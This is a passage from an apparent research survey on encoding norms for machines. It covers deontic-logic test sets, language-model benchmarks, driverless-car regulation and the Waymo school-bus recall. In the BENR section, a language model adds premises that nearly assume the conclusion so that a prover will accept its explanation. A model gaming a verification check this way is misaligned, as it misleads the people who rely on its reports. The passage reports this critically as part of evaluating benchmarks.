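The LogiKEy collection consists of reusable Isabelle/HOL files containing embedded logics, theories written in them, and examples such as the data-protection case. Benzmüller and colleagues present the files as a first step towards a library of ethical reasoners, normative systems and deontic logics. Students have used and extended the files in bachelor's, master's and doctoral projects.

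This collection is more useful for building a reasoner than for testing one. A newcomer can copy a working logic and start experimenting within hours, but the examples mostly show what a logic implies. They don't come with verdicts that lawyers or ethicists have agreed on independently.

### Deontic problems in the TPTP library

TPTP contained about 25,000 problems in 2022, almost all in classical logic. Steen and Sutcliffe (2025), in *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics*, count 215 problems in non-classical logics in version 9.1.0. Only 17 of these use the modal logic D, the basis of standard deontic logic, and six more use D with an extra axiom. Even these 23 may not be about norms, because Steen and Sutcliffe classify problems by their axioms, not their subject. Of the 215 problems, 164 are in the "syntactic" category, which is for problems with no particular subject matter.

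All 215 problems have a single modality, so none can combine obligation with time or belief as separate operators. None uses a conditional obligation such as O(*q*/*p*) either. The format allows much more than these problems use. It has ready-made names for "obligatory" and "permissible", and a tool that accompanies the library can already translate two dyadic deontic logics into higher-order logic.

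A norm library could copy several features of the format. Each file specifies its logic and has a status field for whether the conclusion follows. Difficulty ratings run from 0 for easy problems to 1 for problems that no prover has solved. The format also separates assumptions that hold in every possible world from those that hold only in the actual one, a distinction an encoder needs to separate norms from facts.

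In Steen and Sutcliffe's tests, the provers that worked through higher-order logic solved most of the problems in which the conclusion follows, but identified none of the 25 propositional problems in which it does not follow. A specialised prover for modal logic identified 14 of those 25. This matters for governors, which often need to show that a conclusion does not follow, for example to establish that nothing forbids an action. For this, LogiKEy uses the model finder Nitpick, which Steen and Sutcliffe did not test.

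### Rule sets for robots and roads

The SLEEC rule sets are much closer to real machines. The 233 rules that Feng and colleagues checked come with triggers, deadlines, exceptions, a list of concerns and the conflicts that the rule writers confirmed, which is most of what a tester needs. Someone could turn each conflict into a scenario by adding the verdict that experts want. One such conflict arises when a man refuses help just before the smoke alarm sounds. The 750 test cases for the rehabilitation robot are less useful because their expected answers come from the rules themselves.

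For cars, the Queensland overtaking scenarios come closest to the format above. They include exact facts, a legal source, verdicts and a measure of disagreement, although drivers rather than lawyers judged the manoeuvres.

### Checking explanations in bioethics

Newer test sets are mostly for language models. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (January 2026) introduced BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning), which has 103 items. Forty-seven use patterns typical of bioethics, such as a conflict between two principles. The other 56 cover more general reasoning, and many adapt items from older datasets.

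In one item, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises add that you should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment. An explanation links the two: the patient was not competent, so the refusal does not express an autonomous decision, and the reason to treat remains. The system checks such an explanation in four stages:

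1. A language model translates the premises, explanation and conclusion into a chosen logic.
2. The system checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises do not contradict each other.
3. Isabelle's provers try to derive the conclusion.
4. If they fail, the language model sees the step that failed and revises the explanation. It gets up to three attempts.

The experiment used two language models to compare first-order logic, a standard modal logic called KD, system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic. GPT-4o with KD did best, producing verified explanations for 80 of the 103 items (77.67%). First-order logic did worse overall but best on commonsense reasoning. One advantage of KD is that "obligatory" implies "permitted" by axiom, whereas in first-order logic somebody has to add this as a premise.

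The BENR scores are not enough reason to use KD in a governor, because KD is standard deontic logic, which cannot properly represent what an agent should do after it violates a norm. BENR's five categories of reasoning do not include these contrary-to-duty obligations, which system E handles well, so the test gives little weight to that strength. Badly formed formulas also lowered the scores of the two dyadic logics more, so the scores partly measure how well a language model can write an unfamiliar notation. With 103 items, the margin of error on the best score is about 8 percentage points either way.

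A more basic problem is that the language model may add premises until the proof works. In the fever case, GPT-4o's first revision with KD added a rule that you ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A high score therefore shows that the model can find premises that make an argument valid, but an expert would still have to judge whether those premises are acceptable.

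### Taxes, baggage, immigration and housing

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), released in April, is the largest of these sets, with 6,232 tasks. Each task supplies the relevant rules, the facts of a case and a question, such as how much federal tax someone owes or whether an immigration appeal should succeed. A language model can answer directly or translate the rules and facts into a Prolog program, which then computes the answer.

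The researchers evaluated eight general-purpose models on a hard subset of 251 tasks. The table gives the best score any model achieved by each route. Scores for tax owed and baggage fees are percentages of correct answers. The others are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to the two possible answers, so random guessing on a balanced set gets about 50.

| Task | All tasks | Hard tasks | Best score, direct answer | Best score, with Prolog |
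|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax owed | 100 | 35 | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| True-or-false claims about tax | 276 | 30 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| State housing law | 5,314 | 78 | 32.1 | 46.8 |

Prolog's large apparent benefit on baggage fees depends on worked examples. The model that scored 90.8% saw them, but the models that answered directly did not. Without examples, the best score with Prolog was 40.2%, hardly better than answering directly. On the true-or-false tax claims and the immigration appeals, the best score was lower when models wrote a program. More than 90% of the analysed failures on housing law came from applying the wrong rule, while most of those on baggage fees were numerical mistakes.

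The housing scores are strange because they are worse than random guessing. The researchers built the hard subset by automatic filtering followed by human checks. If the filter favoured questions that models had got wrong, that would explain the low scores. Wrong labels would also explain them, so a housing lawyer should review these questions.

A language model wrote the reference program that comes with each task. Dou and colleagues kept a program if it ran and its answer matched the label, and discarded the task if two attempts failed. On a yes-or-no question, a program with a faulty rule still has a good chance of matching the label. Discarding tasks may also have removed rules that are hard to formalise, which a governor's designer most needs to know about.

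In *DAR* (June 2026), Dou, Jurayj and colleagues gave models the rules as a file that they could search with ordinary command-line tools. With one such set-up, Terminus-KIRA, GPT-5.2's score on tax owed rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36% to 54%. Four of the six open models got worse, one falling from 34% to 11%, but the other two improved, and one of those, Qwen3.5-397B, rose from 53% to 77%, the best score of all. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that agent tools help frontier models and harm open ones. The open models also ran out of time in about a quarter of their trials with this set-up, so part of the decline was due to slowness rather than bad reasoning.

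The two papers' scores can't be compared. In April, GPT-5.1 scored 16% on tax owed when it answered directly, and in June it scored 54% on the same hard tasks under the same condition. A library therefore needs a fixed test procedure as well as fixed questions. All of these models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Despite its name, DeonticBench contains little about how to act. Most of its questions are about what somebody owes or whether somebody qualifies for something, and none requires a machine to choose between a forbidden action and a worse one. It is a good test of whether a model can find and apply the right rule in a long text, which is also necessary for encoding traffic law.

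### Obligation compared with certainty

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) test the logic of "must" and "may" more directly. They wrote 1,120 problems about norms and 960 about knowledge, using matching forms where they could. For example, "you must do it" implies "you may do it" in the same way that "it is certain" implies "it is possible". The comparison shows whether a model has trouble with norms in particular or with this form of reasoning in general.

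Whether GPT-4o did better on norms or on knowledge depended on the task. On one-step inferences without worked examples, it got 84% of the norm problems and 94% of the knowledge problems right. On two-premise arguments, it got 78% right for norms and 63% for knowledge. In the one-step norm problems, it scored 94% when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they contradicted it, as in "it is not obligatory to care for your children". This is a reason to include odd cases in a library, because a governor has to apply the norm it was given even when that norm is unusual.

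Models did surprisingly badly on the step from obligation to permission. One problem was whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". The expected answer is yes, but GPT-4o answered no because "can choose" suggests that you may also choose not to. Many English speakers would agree with GPT-4o, so the answer depends more on the wording of the question than on the model's logic.

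For three of the eleven one-step patterns, the expected answers contradict standard deontic logic. The step from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie" is valid in that logic, but Ozeki and colleagues count it as invalid. They also accept the step from "you may travel to Japan or France" to "you may travel to Japan", which is invalid in the logic. Their choices match ordinary intuition, but a correct prover for standard deontic logic would get every problem of these three kinds wrong.

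### What the existing sets leave out

| Set | Size | Cars, homes or robots | Time | Uncertain facts | Conflicting sources | Who supplied the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic paradoxes | A few sentences each | No | Rarely | No | No | Logicians |
| LogiKEy paper | Two case studies | No | No | No | No | The researchers |
| TPTP 9.1.0, logic D | 23 problems | No such category | No | No | No | Provers and published sources |
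| Queensland overtaking | 40 manoeuvres | Cars | Yes | No | No | The system, compared with drivers |
| SLEEC rules | 233 rules | Robots, among others | Yes | No | Conflicts between rules | Rule writers, for defects only |
| BENR | 103 items | No | No | No | Conflicts between principles | The researchers |
| DeonticBench | 6,232 tasks | No | Dates only | No | No | Earlier datasets and immigration decisions |
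| Norms and knowledge | 2,080 problems | No | No | Only apart from norms | No | The researchers |

The largest sets of scenarios have the least to do with machines that act, and none of the sets includes a smart home. The features missing from these sets appear elsewhere in the literature, but only in single worked examples. The marijuana case has conflicting sources, and the ambulance case has a dirty camera. Turning these examples into scenarios with several versions each would probably improve coverage more than adding another thousand questions about housing law.

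No test set has answers that a panel of qualified experts agreed on independently of the people who built the system or wrote the rules. The immigration decisions come closest, because officials made them for other purposes.

### Memorised answers

A language model's training data may include a test and its answers. Chisholm's paradox appears in textbooks on deontic logic, BENR adapts published items, and Ozeki and colleagues have published their data online. The immigration cases in DeonticBench are public decisions from 2022 to 2025, so the training data may also include their real outcomes. Dou and colleagues supply all the rules and facts with each question, so a model has less need to rely on memory, but it still can.

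People who encode rules for a theorem prover can fit a rule to the public scenarios by adjusting it until it passes them. The effect is similar to memorisation, although the prover itself doesn't memorise. The team that modelled the fox and parrot cases fitted its definitions in this way.

Pairs of scenarios help with both problems. A model that has memorized that the car may pass the van will give the same answer even after the van starts moving. A library could therefore give a governor credit only if it gets every version of a scenario right. Its maintainers could also publish the norms but keep some of the fact patterns secret, so that manufacturers would know which rules apply without knowing the exact questions. New laws and court decisions would supply cases that no existing model has seen.

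### Whose verdict counts as correct

In TPTP, a checked proof settles whether a conclusion follows from the premises. Norm scenarios have no such procedure, and the best authority on the right answer depends on the norm. For law it is a court, but judges rarely rule on the exact case an engineer needs, and a ruling may answer a different question. In DeonticBench, for example, Dou and colleagues count an appeal as accepted if the office sent the case back for another look, which it may do because of missing evidence or a procedural error. A system that correctly concluded that the applicant did not qualify could then be marked wrong.

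The description of the facts can also reveal the verdict. For the immigration cases, a language model summarised the facts from the published decision, and people revised the summary. Whoever summarises a case after reading the outcome may emphasise the facts that decided it. In a norm library, it would be better if one person wrote the facts and others judged them.

For social norms, the people who live with the robot have a better claim than academics to decide the correct verdict, though residents and nurses may disagree. In a home, the verdict often depends on how the parties rank, so the scenario's norms must include that ranking. Otherwise, two experts may appear to disagree about the parents' rules when they actually disagree about whether parents outrank the law.

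A library shouldn't exclude a scenario just because experts disagree about it. A governor should match the experts when they agree, but when they don't, the right output may be to report that the question is open and take the most cautious action that nobody objects to. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between these two kinds of scenario, as well as whether the governor's errors block lawful actions or allow unlawful ones, which matters more to a passenger than the total number of errors.

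### Who would maintain it

TPTP is a good model for the technical side. Its maintainers publish fixed, numbered releases. They change one part of the number when they add problems and another when they correct errors, so a researcher can state exactly which version a test used. They record where each problem came from, and if they withdraw a file, they rename it and add a note explaining why. They released version 10.0.0 on 8 November 2026, 33 years after the first version.

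The TPTP library grows mainly in the fields where its contributors work. Sutcliffe (2026), who runs it, announced 97 new higher-order problems in June, in areas such as graph theory, set theory and software verification. The manual's list of subjects includes philosophy, management and geography, but not law. Anyone who wanted to add norm scenarios would first have to propose a category for them.

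A norm library would also need upkeep that TPTP does not, because the correct verdict on a traffic scenario can change when a legislature amends the rule or a court recognises an exception. Someone who knows the law of the country concerned would have to review each scenario regularly.

Encoding the scenarios would cost far less than having experts judge them. The Italian coders needed four seconds per character. At that rate, a 900-character scenario takes an hour, and a thousand of them take one person about seven months. Judging them would mean paying several experts for each scenario, and paying them again when the law changes.

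University groups have the skills to start such a library, but their funding usually ends after a few years. Manufacturers have the money but also an interest in scenarios that their products pass. For cars, a traffic authority or standards body would have the most credibility, perhaps with a university running the software. But an authority might hesitate to publish verdicts on hypothetical cases, because a manufacturer could later cite them in court.

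## What separates the worked examples from a deployed system

Driverless cars already carry passengers on public roads, where they must obey the kinds of rules that researchers have been encoding. The main international regulations set standards for how the cars behave and let manufacturers choose how the software represents traffic law. A manufacturer could either use a governor or train the car and test the result.

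### What regulators require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires automated lane-keeping systems to obey local traffic rules. It covers cars on motorway-type roads with a driver available to take over, and the manufacturer must demonstrate compliance to a testing body.

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, impose the same duty on cars without a driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026. An encoder could write some of the 2022 norms almost directly into a governor. The car must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it cannot avoid a risk to somebody's life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put its passengers' lives above those of people outside. Other provisions are harder to encode. Where traffic law sets no rule, a vehicle with standing passengers must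 keep its acceleration below 2.4 m/s², but it may exceed this limit when the risks make that appropriate, for example in an emergency.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A companion regulation, for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

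Both texts rely on a "safety case", which Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their cars obey traffic rules and drive at least as safely as a competent human. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) confirm that the regulations rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests. A governor could supply part of the safety case, but manufacturers can build one without a governor.

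The drafters also had trouble defining the atom "other road user". In May, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that it should include animals. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

Under the European rules, the manufacturer answers for the system's design because it must declare the system free of unreasonable safety risks. In the United States, police can issue a citation for a single violation, while the federal regulator can treat a pattern of violations as a vehicle defect. Both happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

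### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and drove past the stop arm. The incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the incident.

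By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025) quotes the district's lawyer, who wrote that five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were using the buses. NHTSA followed up by email (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend its service.

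Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are programmed to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the path. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

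The violations continued, and by January 2026 the count had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

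The update did not end the violations, and at least one of the later ones had a different cause. But the timing of the incidents does not show that the cars got worse. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, while the period since covers nearly a year and far more encounters with buses. School districts were also watching more closely.

### Which violations a governor could have stopped

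The fault behind the recall is close to an ideal case for a governor. The car had recognised the bus and was already yielding to it. It also had a rule about buses, which it followed until another consideration outranked it. In defeasible deontic logic, the two norms and their ranking would take three lines:

- bus: *signals active* ⇒ [O] *stay stopped*
- flow: *impeding a priority vehicle* ⇒ [O] ¬*stay stopped*
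- bus ≫ flow

With the third line, it doesn't matter if the prediction software wrongly reports that the car is impeding the bus. Without that line, the reasoner would derive neither duty. A tool like the one Feng and colleagues used on their robots could have found the conflict before release, since it arises from just two conditions. The European rules also contain the conflict, since they require cars both to obey traffic law and to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic.

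A governor would have been much less useful on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was loading children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, the empty car first stopped correctly for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A governor with the right rule would still have approved the manoeuvre if it had relied on that wrong answer.

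A more cautious encoding could have kept the car stopped. The norm could require the car to wait until it can rule out active signals, and a further rule could prevent one person's answer from overriding the cameras. Someone would then have to decide how a car gets moving again when its cameras are wrong, which is presumably why Waymo has remote assistants.

Five other vehicles passed that bus illegally. A car that learned the norm from the surrounding traffic would have learned that drivers don't stop for school buses.

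The Atlanta incident is harder to classify. The car approached from the right, and the stop arm was on the bus's left side, so the car may not have detected the arm until it was already turning. Waymo dates the first known case of the recalled fault to the same day, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded, but does not give the location in its report. If the Atlanta car failed to detect the signals, a governor could not have applied its rule.

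A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows another limit. A Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, and she had minor injuries. Waymo said on its website that the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. No check on the decision to brake would have helped, because the car braked as soon as it could. A duty to drive more slowly past a school when children are arriving might have helped. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

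After these incidents, the safety engineer Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating once it has proof that its cars are breaking road rules. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. For a whole fleet, the contrary-to-duty obligation is that if the cars are passing school buses and the fix is unproven, they ought to stay away from bus routes at school hours. A governor inside one car cannot derive this obligation, because the evidence comes from the other cars.

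### What Waymo has disclosed about its rules

In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo when its cars or remote assistants may decide to pass a stopped school bus. It also asked whether Waymo believes its approach complies with each applicable law, on what basis, and how it assesses its cars' ability to obey traffic law. A company with a governor could answer much of this by providing its encoded rules and a log of the governor's verdicts.

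In its recall report, Waymo discloses that its software weighed two considerations and gave the wrong one priority, but not how the software represents them. The description would fit a written rule with a missing exception, a planner that adds up penalties with badly chosen weights, or a trained model. An outside engineer therefore can't tell from the report whether the fix sets a general priority or patches one kind of encounter.

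A manufacturer may also have a reason not to write its rules down, since explicit norms make a system easier to inspect and the company bears most of the risk of that inspection. Suppose its cars sometimes cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist. If they learned to do this in training, the company can call it an error when a regulator asks. But if the company encoded an exception with no basis in law, the rule file is evidence that it intended the violation.

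### Answering in time

Benzmüller and colleagues argue that undecidability often does not hinder "efficient experimentation", but a car on the road needs more than that. At 30 mph it covers 13 metres every second, so the published run times mean very different things in traffic:

| System | Measured time | Distance covered at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser on the Highway Code (Collenette and colleagues) | About 1 millisecond per query | 1 cm |
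| Rule enforcer for a rehabilitation robot (De Sanctis and colleagues) | 76 milliseconds on average, 104 at most | 1 m, 1.4 m |
| Planner with penalty points (Tummala and Inclezan) | 4 to 19 seconds per scenario | 54 to 255 m |
| Queensland overtaking checker (Bhuiyan and colleagues) | Not measured | Unknown |

The systems do different jobs, so these figures don't rank them. The adviser's figure leaves out the time needed to form beliefs about the road, which could easily be longer than the query time. Evaluating the rules was a very small part of the enforcer's delay, which also includes passing messages around the robot. This is encouraging, because engineers know how to speed up communication. But the Queensland simulator produces new data every 50 milliseconds, and a governor with the enforcer's delay would fall behind.

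None of these figures guarantees a maximum delay either. A braking system needs a limit that holds every time, and a delay could exceed the longest of the 750 measured. Engineers could probably establish a limit for simple rule languages, because they can work out how the time grows with the number of clauses, but not for a higher-order prover, which may run forever.

### What to do when time runs out

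Every governor with a deadline needs a default action in case it misses the deadline. A car waiting behind a van can stay in its lane, but for a car already on the wrong side of the road, staying there may be the most dangerous choice.

The European rules already provide a general fallback. If a failure prevents the system from driving, the car must carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². Within that limit, stopping from 30 mph takes at least 3.4 seconds and 22 metres. The car must not set off again until its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

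Stopping the car when a check times out would work if timeouts were rare, but a governor that makes 20 checks a second makes 72,000 an hour. If one check in a million timed out, each car would make an unplanned stop about every 14 hours of driving, and a fleet of 3,000 cars driving at once would make more than 200 such stops an hour. Some would be beside a solid white line, where British law restricts stopping.

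It would make more sense to use the slow prover during development than in the car. Engineers could use it to look for contradictions and missing priorities, then translate the finished rules into a simpler language that a small program can evaluate within a fixed time. They would have to prove that the translation preserves every verdict. That proof would be new work, because LogiKEy's faithfulness proofs cover translation in the other direction, from a deontic logic into higher-order logic.

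### Changing the rules in a working fleet

Supporters of explicit norms point out that an encoder can change a rule without retraining anything. Waymo's recall gives a rough idea of how much time this would save. The first known incident was on 22 September 2025. Engineers identified the cause in October, a safety committee approved the change on 30 October, and the last car received it on 17 November, 56 days after the incident. The final 18 days were spent validating and distributing the software.

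With a governor, the engineers might have found the cause within hours, because the log would have shown which norm overrode the others. Writing the missing priority would have taken minutes. But they would still have needed to validate the change and distribute it gradually, so the governor would realistically have saved a few weeks at the start of the process.

The recall also shows that a rule can go wrong even if nobody has edited it. The features for not impeding other vehicles were in the software before August and caused no known trouble. They became dangerous when Waymo changed the prediction method, which altered how often the condition "impeding" came out true. A team with a governor would therefore have to rerun its norm scenarios after every change to the cameras, maps or prediction software, using the facts that the new software produces.

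When a legislature amends a traffic rule, the new version has to take effect on the same day throughout that jurisdiction and nowhere else. The governor must also keep the old version, since a court may later ask whether a manoeuvre was lawful at the time. The European rules would help, because they require each recorded event to identify the software version that was running. The norms in the published governors are easy to edit, but they haven't been updated to match a real body of law through a series of amendments.

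### Certifying the whole chain

A verdict on a manoeuvre depends on the statute, its encoding, the logic, the reasoner, the queries that set each atom's truth value, the sensors, sometimes a remote assistant, and finally the controls that carry out the decision. Researchers have tested or proved properties of individual parts. For example, Benzmüller's machine-checked faithfulness proof covers one modal logic, and the 750 tests of the rehabilitation robot cover its rule engine. A certifier needs to know how often all the parts together give the wrong result.

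School buses show how accurate a deployed system's inputs must be. Waymo's safety chief told a local news station in January 2026 that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. Suppose the bus's signals are active in 5,000 encounters a week, and the rules and the reasoner are perfect. If the atom *signals active* is wrongly set to false in one of every 10,000 such encounters, the fleet will still pass a bus illegally once every two weeks on average.

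The European approval process requires much of the right evidence. A manufacturer must describe the software architecture, explain how it chose its test scenarios, assess the credibility of its tools and state how uncertain its results are. It must also verify that the system follows traffic rules. A governor would make some of this documentation easier to write, because the manufacturer could list the encoded rules and show which scenarios test each one.

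The requirements for recording data are weaker. The car must note when it starts and finishes an intentional lane crossing, but it only has to store that note if an event such as a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or an aborted lane change follows within 30 seconds. A car could cross a solid line illegally every day, and the regulation would not require it to keep a record unless such an event followed. Waymo's violations came to light largely because the buses had cameras. A governor's log would record such crossings with the rule and the facts behind each verdict, but regulators would have to demand the log, and somebody would have to check it against independent evidence. In the January incident, for example, the log would have shown a lawful manoeuvre past a bus with no active signals.

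### When experts would bend the rule

Regulators require driverless cars to comply with traffic law, but many people who work on them want the cars to have some latitude. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts about ordinary driving. In their main case, a car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed on a road with solid double yellow lines. The oncoming lane is empty, but there is no legal place to pass in sight.

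The experts' reasons fell into 13 categories, from moral principles down to the control of braking and steering. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the law, depending on the circumstances. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car should be able to deviate from a rule, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine important values. Prakken similarly argued that cars should be guided rather than governed by rules.

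The interviews are good evidence of which reasons specialists consider relevant, but poor evidence of how much latitude a car should have. The researchers found participants through their contacts and referrals. Twelve of the 18 worked in academia, and only one was listed as specialising in automated vehicle law. Nobody represented the police, or the cyclists who might object to cars squeezing past.

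Some of these dilemmas also disappear when the law is specific enough. The British Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist who is doing 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. If the cyclist in the example were doing 15 mph, the car would have to wait in Britain. A governor can apply that rule without an ethical theory, and a legislature that thinks the wait is unreasonable can raise the 10 mph threshold.

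Where the law has no exception for passing a cyclist, the designer has three unattractive options. The governor can block the manoeuvre and hold up traffic for miles. It can allow the manoeuvre under an exception the company invented, which conflicts with the duty to comply. Or it can refer the decision to a remote human, who may have less information about the scene than the car has. A company that wants its cars to pass the cyclist would do better to ask the regulator for a written exception, and an encoded norm would at least give both sides exact wording to discuss.

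### Whether machines should make moral decisions at all

Better engineering would not resolve every objection. The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins question whether anyone should build artificial moral agents, and find the usual reasons unconvincing. One such reason is that these machines would prevent harm, but a machine can be safe without being a moral agent. A lift, for example, is safe because it won't move with its doors open.

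A supporter of governors can accept this argument and still defend using one in a car that checks the rule on solid lines. Like a speed limiter, the governor doesn't have to understand why the rule exists or take responsibility for following it. People made the rule, and the manufacturer remains answerable for the car. Benzmüller and colleagues invite the objection by calling their component an "ethical reasoner" and its users' products "ethical intelligent agents", but most of what they propose would work just as well without the word "ethical".

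The objection has more force in the home. When the smart house decides whether to report a teenager to the police, or a care robot decides whether to override a man's refusal of help, it is making a decision that people would normally expect a responsible person to make. The judgement belongs only partly to the people who wrote and ranked the norms, because they did not foresee every case and the resident cannot argue with them when the machine gets it wrong. For decisions like these, it seems wiser to limit the governor to preventing clear harm and have it pass everything else to a person.

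Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield argue in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that a robot must predict what would be good or bad for a person in order to help them, and that the same prediction can be used to harm them. They showed with a humanoid robot that a small change to its ethical layer could make it compete with a person or act against them instead of helping.

This is a real weakness, though any software that controls a machine has it too. The European rules require protection against unauthorised access, and a manufacturer can make the governor reject any set of norms that lacks a valid digital signature. A written norm is also easier to inspect than a trained network, so an auditor is more likely to notice if somebody has reversed it. However, signatures do not protect against a manufacturer or owner who is entitled to change the norms and chooses bad ones. That would require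 someone outside the company who can read the norms and test the machine without warning.
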